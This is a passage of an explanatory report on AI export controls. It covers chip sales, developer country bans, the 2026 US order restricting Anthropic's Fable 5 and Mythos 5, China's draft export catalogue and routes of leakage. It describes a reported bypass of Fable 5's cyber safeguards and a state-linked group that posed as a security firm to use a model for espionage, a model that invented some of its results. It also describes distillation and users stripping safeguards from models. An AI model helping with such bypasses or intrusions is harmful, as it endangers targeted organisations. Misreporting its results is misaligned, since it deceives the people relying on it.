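Some middle-tier countries have obtained chips by negotiating directly with Washington. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100 by the TPP measure, so each authorisation exceeded the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

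Negotiation lets officials fit the conditions to a particular buyer, which a uniform cap cannot do. It also favours wealthy buyers, who can offer more than poorer countries with equally good controls against diversion. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. Such investment may benefit the United States, but it does not show that chips in the Emirates will be safe from diversion.

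In January 2026, BIS also eased its rules on exporting some chips to China. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed (BIS, 2026). BIS gives the example of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Total sales of a given chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and sellers must screen their customers.

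Nvidia was by then selling faster chips to American customers, so the change did not give China equal access. But the change is hard to reconcile with the Diffusion Rule's reasoning. In January 2025 BIS judged it too risky to let Poland import large numbers of H100s without a cap. A year later it was willing to consider allowing sales of comparable chips to China, the country whose access the controls were meant to prevent.

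The government is also promoting exports. President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to support packages of American chips, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the Commerce Department asked for public comments that October (Federal Register (2025)). Companies in the programme must still comply with export controls, so they may need licences to sell to a country even when the government is promoting exports there.

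### Developers' own bans

AI developers also restrict access by country, including the hosted access that the Diffusion Rule left open. OpenAI offers its models only in countries on a published list, which does not include China. In July 2024, it began blocking developers who connected from unlisted countries.

Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped serving any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner is excluded even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. Like BIS's headquarters test, this rule is meant to stop a company from gaining access through a foreign subsidiary.

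Developers set these bans in their terms of service, so they can adopt or drop one without a public rulemaking. A refused customer cannot apply for a licence, but it can go to another developer with looser terms or download an open-weight model, including a Chinese one.

### How the AI tiers compare with the arms rules

The Diffusion Rule and the ITAR favoured different countries. The broadest ITAR exemptions are for Canada, Australia and Britain, while the Diffusion Rule's top tier also included Ireland, which is outside NATO, and Taiwan, which the United States does not formally recognise as a state. Their lists of restricted countries were more alike, because BIS built the rule's bottom tier from the countries under US arms embargoes.

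Australia and Britain had a clearer way to gain better treatment under the arms rules, because Congress had tied the AUKUS exemption to having export controls comparable to those of the United States. The Diffusion Rule had no equivalent procedure for joining the eighteen top-tier countries. A middle-tier government could at most get its cap doubled, and it would have had to negotiate the assurances. Companies had a better route, since the rule detailed the security standards they had to meet.

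BIS published its two criteria, its list of partners, and the size of every cap. That was more than the Biden administration disclosed that same month about which countries qualified for easier missile exports. The November 2026 rule names its five additional countries and gives diversion as the reason. Malaysia therefore knows what problem to work on, but not how much improvement would be enough.

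A different system would let any country import AI chips if it regulated AI well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify national rules for advanced AI, and only countries that passed could import chips. Poland would then know what it had to do to qualify, and an outside body would judge whether it had done it. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. China could also qualify, which the United States would be unlikely to accept while it regards Chinese military use of AI as the main danger.

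## The 2026 order barring foreigners from two AI models

The AI Diffusion Rule left hosted access unrestricted. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted hosted access to two models for all foreigners, including those in allied countries. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is still unclear whether export law allows this.

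### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers (smaller AI systems) to detect and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had much the same capability as Mythos 5.

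Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

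The order covered a Canadian student in Boston on a temporary visa and a British government department, but not US citizens or permanent residents. The ITAR let some foreign employers screen their own staff instead of getting a licence, but the order offered no such alternative.

The order formally required a licence, but in practice it was a ban because Anthropic had no licence when it took effect. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, since an internet connection shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship. Within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

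### How dangerous was the bypass?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In Sacks's account, the company put its consumer product ahead of safety, and officials turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

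Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find such bypasses. Before the release, American and British government testers, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to define that power and set a fair and transparent process for using it.

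Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. It says several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find them too. If so, this is a clear case of foreign availability, because a Chinese intelligence officer who lost access to Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with a Chinese model. But the tests covered only those vulnerabilities. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone would extend the method to more dangerous tasks, and that they would not hear about it in time.

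Anthropic had a commercial interest in its own test results. But it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its safeguards before and after it strengthened them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting the decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But the warning came from Amazon, which had little to gain from a shutdown because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials may have been sincerely worried and also more willing to act against Anthropic than against another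 company.

Nationality was a poor test for this danger, because a working bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a Russian spy. The administration had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model for everyone, which suggests that officials were not mainly concerned with who the users were. They probably restricted foreigners because export law gave them a power over foreigners' access that they lacked over Americans'.

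### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement for Fable 5 remained.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This made sense because Anthropic already knew the model's customers and could restore their access one organisation at a time. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards in dispute.

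The exemption also meant that Anthropic no longer had to check the nationality of each user at those organisations. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American electricity company, but not at an electricity company in Lyon. The AUKUS exemption for arms similarly relies on approved companies to control access. But it covers British and Australian companies, whereas the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American and operate or defend critical infrastructure. At the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

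On the same day, another AI company announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step. The government could thus influence who got a new model first without issuing an export order.

Lutnick announced on 30 June that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both Anthropic models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

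By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, linked the withdrawal to promises from Anthropic, including one to look for and address security problems proactively. Anthropic says it will give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly and provide computing power for government research. It says these commitments partly continue existing work.

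Both sides could claim that events proved them right. The government got stronger safeguards and closer cooperation within three weeks. Anthropic could say that it had fixed a minor problem, and that officials could have requested the same fix without shutting down a product used around the world. Anthropic's readiness to cooperate is weak evidence for either view, because the company was preparing to go public and, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, investors would worry about a government that could turn off its models at any time.

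### Is hosted access an export?

American companies do not normally need an export licence to let foreigners use their software online. If an accountant in Munich uses an American tax program through her browser, she receives the results while the program stays on the company's server. The Commerce Department treated Fable 5 differently. Whether the law supports this depends on whether the department was trying to control the model's weights, some of its answers or all use of it.

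Export law applies most naturally to weights, which are the technology itself. But customers with hosted access never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users of Fable 5, in the United States or abroad. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could have kept some researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. Over time it would also make it harder for American companies to recruit foreign scientists.

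A control on dangerous answers would address the government's concern more directly. The EAR define "technology" broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks can be controlled items, so Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to build them might be controlled technology. Giving that answer to a foreigner would then be an export, even though the model had not moved.

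This theory justifies a much narrower restriction than the June order imposed. Most people who use Fable 5 receive nothing that would help a cyberattack, and an answer about French grammar is not controlled technology under any reading of the rules. To restrict all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about that. The letter did not identify which controlled items the answers would help someone make or use. It named the two models, and Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

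### The case against treating all use as an export

The letter took the broadest position, that letting a foreigner use the model at all is an export. For users inside the United States, this depends on the deemed-export rule, and therefore on what counts as a release. A release has to reveal the technology. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access.

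Suppose our Canadian student in Boston asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet. She sees the result, but not the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. If it is not a release, the department had no authority under this rule to stop her.

The rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, so an American company can give the student a working copy of a program in object code without making a deemed export to Canada. A user of a hosted model gets less than that, since she receives only the model's answers.

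For users abroad, the department would have to show that the model had left the country. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it restricted Fable 5. An agency can change its position, but it normally has to explain why, and the letter to Anthropic did not mention the change.

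The best argument for the department is based on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A rival that sends millions of questions to Fable 5 can transfer some of its abilities to its own model without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's capability, it seems artificial to say that users have received none of its technology.

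Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the rules still do not treat object code as a release. The comparison is legally sound, but it may understate the practical problem, since distillation could be much easier than reconstructing a large program. Even so, the argument from distillation supports limits on customers who collect answers in bulk, and is a weak reason to stop one student from using a model to correct a spreadsheet.

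Anthropic could also have argued, less convincingly, that Fable 5 was published software, which the EAR generally do not cover. Harvard Law Review suggests that a widely available model might qualify for that exclusion. But people could only send questions to Fable 5, not download it. If using a hosted model does not count as receiving it, then offering it to the public does not count as publishing it.

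### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

The department cited two legal provisions in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the EAR, covers military-intelligence users and uses in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to those users or uses.

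The letter nevertheless covered every foreign person. The Diffusion Rule would have let many French companies receive the weights of an advanced American model without a licence, while the June order barred all French companies from even using Fable 5. Mayer Brown says that using these grounds to impose a requirement regardless of country or end use has no precedent.

One possible defence of this breadth is that a ban on Russian users alone would probably not stop a Russian intelligence officer from opening an account from Paris under a false name. BIS had used similar reasoning in 2025 when it limited chip sales to countries that were not themselves a threat. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

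But the same officer could open an account from Boston and claim to be American. To stop him, an order would have to require proof of identity from everyone, and Anthropic had no system for checking such proof. The letter identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible and gave no criteria for allies to regain access.

### Congress and the courts

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items the EAR already cover. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority, since otherwise Congress would have no need to grant it. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of this, because legislators sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt.

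The bill was still pending at the end of June. In November 2026 BIS was still regulating remote computing through licences for the chips in data centres, which suggests it had not gained a general power over remote services. The bill also does not specify which models to control. BIS has removed the list entry for model weights, so it would need a new entry or another letter. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. Developers would then know in advance whether a new model was likely to need a licence.

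The Commerce Department could also look to the Treasury's financial sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services. But the Treasury acts under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict many kinds of transactions, whereas the Commerce Department can act only if there is an export. The Act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review concludes that neither law squarely supports the June order.

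Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

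The government withdrew the order a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, but they can continue if the government could easily reimpose it. No ruling in Legion's case appears to be public as of early December 2026. In announcing the withdrawal, the department did not concede that it lacked the power to impose the controls. Another developer that receives such a letter would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between obeying and going to court. Anthropic obeyed within hours because a court challenge would have taken far longer.

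### China's draft catalogue

Four months after the American order, China proposed controls that distinguish between using a model and receiving its technology. In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

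In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson explained that the controls would apply to models when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Most AI technology could still be exported freely.

Suppose a bank in Paris wants to use a Chinese model containing restricted technology. If the bank uses the model through the developer's website or connects its own software to the developer's servers, no technology is exported and the developer needs no licence. If the developer installs the model on the bank's servers, it needs permission. If the developer runs the model on its own cloud servers in Europe, the controls still apply, but it may qualify for an automatic licence because it keeps control of the model. The June order would have required an American developer to get a licence in all three cases.

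The draft does not follow this distinction perfectly, because it also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, which give the user a copy. The ministry may consider these small versions less sensitive, but this reason does not appear in the published explanation.

The draft would prohibit exporting some technologies to any foreign recipient, including technology for generating malicious code with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would cover core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Companies could still apply to export AI-assisted tools for discovering software vulnerabilities, which are restricted rather than prohibited.

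The exemption for hosted use would help Chinese companies keep foreign customers while retaining control of the weights. It would do little about the danger Sacks described, because a user who bypasses a hosted model's safeguards can get dangerous help without obtaining the model. The Chinese government would have to rely on the developer to detect and block that user, as the American government relied on Anthropic after June.

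The controls are also surprisingly lenient on open-weight models, given that they are meant to prevent dangerous technology from spreading. A company could generally get an automatic licence to publish a model, and technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. So a Chinese developer might need a full review to install a restricted model for one French bank, but only a quick filing to release it to everyone. The ministry says it wants to encourage open development. China may also gain more from having foreigners build on its models than it loses by giving up control of them.

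The draft revision would favor some recipients, although the ministry says it targets no particular country, region or company. It would give extra help to technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. Officials would also decide individual applications for restricted technology, which leaves room for unequal treatment even where the wording is neutral, as with Wassenaar's lists.

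Companies already have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases in which a foreigner gains control of the Chinese owner. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models online, which did not require registration.

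The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. No final catalogue appears to have followed by 5 December, and the registration requirement continues until one takes effect. Exporters must state the recipient, the destination and the intended use. Officials would need the same facts if they later decided to treat some countries more strictly than others.

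## How controlled technology reaches excluded recipients

Officials who decide on export licences rely heavily on what the exporter and the buyer tell them about the recipient and the intended use. Either may lie, and an honest buyer may later resell the goods. An excluded country can also steal the technology, copy it, or buy something similar from another supplier. Closing one of these routes of leakage may not affect the others.

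### False papers and middlemen

During the Cold War, Soviet buyers got embargoed goods through dummy companies in the West, agents inside foreign firms, and real firms willing to break the law for profit. They also bought goods legally for civilian work and diverted them to the military. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) takes this account from a CIA report and cites a press estimate that the Soviet Union illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents between the late 1970s and 1985.

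King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how machines for making submarine propellers reached the Soviet Union through several companies, in sales that became a scandal in 1987. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached a small Japanese trading company that had an office in Moscow. The trading company went to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, and one of Japan's largest trading houses brokered the deal. In 1981 Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, cut along nine axes at once and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The machines could make smoother propellers, which make a submarine quieter and harder to track.

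CoCom's rules barred selling the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two axes and were for an electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its controls were for less sophisticated machines. Both ministries approved the exports. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, each with five axes, by passing them off as drilling equipment.

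The sellers were real businesses, so officials looking for front companies would have missed the sale. Someone had to examine the machines or hear from an insider to discover the lie. In one account, an employee of the small trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported the sale to CoCom. In another, American defence officials discovered it after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Japan's trade ministry had received a tip from a source in Moscow but believed the company's denials, according to The Christian Science Monitor. CoCom could hardly have investigated for itself with about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, figures reported by Wrubel.

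Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. They vary too widely to be of much use, except as a sign that the damage may have been far greater than the $28 million Toshiba Machine received for the eight machines.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. The United States declined to renew a Toshiba subsidiary's distribution licence and audited the parent company's internal controls, according to a document in CIA files (1987). Nearly three years later, a National Academies study found that Japan appeared committed to much stricter enforcement. These measures did not recover the machines, which had been cutting metal in Leningrad since the early 1980s.

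### Resale by a friendly country

Israel buys American weapons and exports its own. In the 1990s it agreed to sell China the Phalcon, an airborne radar that could track up to 60 targets within 250 miles, according to The National Interest's *Israel and China*. China had no such system, while Taiwan had four American aircraft that did the same job.

In June 1996 the United States learned of Israel's sale of the Phalcon radar to China, but it did not object publicly until late 1999, the Arms Control Association reports. The State Department's spokesman then said there was "no reason to believe" that the radar contained any American-controlled technology. The association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* explains that American law therefore could not prohibit the sale. On that view, the Phalcon was an Israeli product and selling it was not a retransfer. The United States pressed Israel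 to cancel the sale anyway, and Israel did so in July 2000. It eventually paid China $350 million in compensation.

The dispute over the Harpy came closer to a true retransfer. The Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles over an area and attacks any hostile radar that switches on. Israeli officials said they were only refurbishing drones that China had bought with American consent. According to FlightGlobal, American officials believed Israel was upgrading them with technology the United States had shared. They feared China could use the improved drones against American and Taiwanese command centres in a war.

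In 2005 the United States suspended cooperation with Israel on several projects, including the Joint Strike Fighter (later the F-35), and reportedly demanded details of more than 60 Israeli security deals with China, according to the Arms Control Association. Later that year the two governments agreed to consult on Israeli arms sales, and Israel promised to follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls and set up a more formal system of its own. American technology transfers then resumed in stages, Defense Industry Daily's *Follow-Up* reports. *Between Beijing and Washington*, a study of Israeli technology transfers, describes the two disputes as turning points in Israel's export controls.

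The Harpy dispute was hard to settle because inspectors can identify American parts more easily than American know-how. An engineer who has worked on a shared project may use what she learned there without copying any document. But the United States could put pressure on Israel without proving its case in court, because Israel wanted the F-35 and depended on American technology for many other weapons. Such pressure works on a country that expects future supplies, but it would have worked much less well on the Soviet Union.

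### Theft, copying and other suppliers

Someone who steals the knowledge of how to make a machine may be able to produce many of them, while stealing the machine itself yields only one. Wrubel reports that Soviet intelligence became less interested in finished products and more interested in the know-how behind them. Soviet mainframes copied IBM's 360 and 370 series, and the Soviet Agat personal computer copied the Apple II. This copying took time and skill. Soviet engineers spent much effort between 1967 and 1972 working out how IBM's machines had been built, and IBM had moved on to newer models in the meantime.

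A refused buyer doesn't have to steal or develop a technology if another country will sell it something comparable. China, for example, sold large drones to Arab governments when the United States refused to. This foreign availability is often the most damaging form of leakage in export controls, because the sale can be legal, which leaves the excluding government with nobody to punish.

Software is the easiest controlled technology to copy. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more permissive rules. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that officials made this change because they recognized that they could not contain published mathematics, and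 that a trained AI model, which is also a file, cannot be contained either.

The comparison with encryption software holds for open-weight models but is weaker for models whose developers keep the weights secret. Anyone with the right training could read about encryption methods and write a new program, but reproducing an advanced model from published research takes a great deal of computing power and money. Zimmermann's program was also already circulating when the government investigated him, whereas a government can still try to keep secret weights from spreading.

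### What end-use checks can show

A recipient's written assurances give the exporting government grounds to punish a breach, but somebody has to visit the recipient to discover one.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks commercial arms exports. Before approving a licence, officials may confirm that the foreign buyer exists and placed the order. After shipment, they may confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer stores and uses them as promised. The department began checks on more than 390 licences and applications in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 292 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. In 2024 the unfavourable share was more than a third, according to the same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

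An unfavourable result does not prove that anyone diverted weapons. The most common cause in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In another 29, officials had found damaging information about a foreign party or considered the party unreliable. They could not confirm the order or delivery in 20 cases or the foreign party's existence in nine, and storage was not secure in five. Some of these buyers may have been hiding something, but others may just have kept poor records or resented the visit.

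The 27% is also a poor estimate of how many recipients break the rules, because officials do not choose cases at random. They compare the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities and use the matches to decide whom to check. Here is an invented example of how much this can matter:

- Of 10,000 recipients, 500 are on a watch list. Of those, 30% break the rules, compared with 1% of the other 9,500.
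- Officials check 300 recipients from the list and 50 of the others.
- They should find about 90 offenders on the list and perhaps one elsewhere, or 26% of the 350 they checked.
- In the whole population there are 150 + 95 = 245 offenders, or about 2.5%.

The real share could be lower or higher than 27%, since an inspection can also miss a buyer who resells the goods the following month. The fall since 2024 does not prove that recipients are behaving better, because officials checked more cases and may have chosen less suspicious ones. The regional figures are even less reliable. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable rate rose from 17% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks, so a handful of cases could have caused the whole increase.

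Weapons that the US government supplies directly to other governments go through a separate system. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken the terms of those transfers. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show GAO that it had determined whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting. The actual number of violations could therefore be far higher than three.

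Penalty totals have a similar limitation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, which it describes as an 18-fold increase. Larger penalties give exporters a stronger reason to examine their customers. But the total could rise because violations became more common, investigators caught more of them, or one very large case settled.

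### How AI chips get through

AI chips are physical goods and reach excluded buyers by many of the same routes as machine tools. A seller can misstate who the customer is, or a buyer in a permitted country can resell the chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies use both lawful and unlawful channels to get the equipment, chips and models they need.

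Lawful channels seem important. The committee found that China buys large volumes of advanced AI chips legally and gets around the controls by renting computing power from cloud companies. The November 2026 rule blocks much of this renting, but only for large amounts of computing power.

Illegal imports are much harder to measure. A successful smuggler leaves no accurate customs record, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence, such as sales that look too large for a small country or offers on Chinese markets. A prosecution reveals one route and the minimum number of chips that went through it. More prosecutions may mean more smuggling or better policing, as with the penalties.

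Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls depend on abilities they do not provide. Officials would need to verify who is using a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through another country, and stop an excluded buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. Blue Lantern's inspectors can look for a missile launcher in a depot, but an inspector who finds the right number of chips in a data centre may still not know whose model they are training.

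Technical checks might help with that. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari also reviews proposals for chips that would count their own operations and stop when they reach a licensed limit. Developing these chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four years.

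Leaky controls can still limit an excluded country's computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, although they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong and much cheaper model. It attributes DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to training data produced by other AI systems. Cody has doubts about controlling models, but he thinks limits on the most advanced chipmaking machines have clearly slowed China down. These machines are far harder to smuggle than chips because they are bulky and very few manufacturers make them.

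### Distillation and disguised users

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still try distillation, which means training its own model on that model's answers. Each question may look like ordinary use, so the provider has to check for suspicious patterns across many requests and accounts.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In October Anthropic said that such attempts had targeted its Claude models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the company's countermeasures, which included stopping users from editing the record of a conversation, as some had allegedly done to extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October the US government had not put any of the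 accused companies on the Entity List over distillation.

It is hard to know how much the Chinese companies gained. A provider can see that someone collected millions of answers, but not how much those answers improved the other model. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies and officials have an interest in treating distillation as the main reason, because that makes the Chinese achievement look less impressive and supports tighter controls.

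Excluded users can also use a hosted model directly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it believes, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but the group got access anyway and claimed to be a security company doing authorised tests. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski add that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that the hackers had to check the model's work because it invented some results. Anthropic caught the group from how it used the model, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run their own copy.

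### How far open-weight models trail

The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so an American export rule cannot withhold them from China. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

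The institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that month. Their results, reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, suggest that the gap varies with the task. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. According to Cody, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the June order had left available to foreigners, also completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. One success in ten attempts is too little evidence to rank the two models, but Kimi K3 seems to have been close to a model that American companies were selling worldwide weeks before.

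Kimi K3 was much further behind on a harder test, which used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never took full control and ran its own code, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than these figures suggest.

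The June order against Anthropic made the alternatives more attractive. The next day, Lawfare reports, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model marketed with a promise of borderless access. Z.ai must have trained the model long before it knew about the order, but the order may well have helped it find customers.

### What governments can still control after publication

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and that users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after release, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

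The most obvious remaining chokepoint is the computing power to run the model. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 H100s. A government or a large company can get 18 chips even under strict controls. It would need many more to run thousands of copies at once, and even more to train a successor. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely an excluded country uses a published model, but they probably can't prevent it from using the model. They don't restrict the use of models small enough to run on a personal device.

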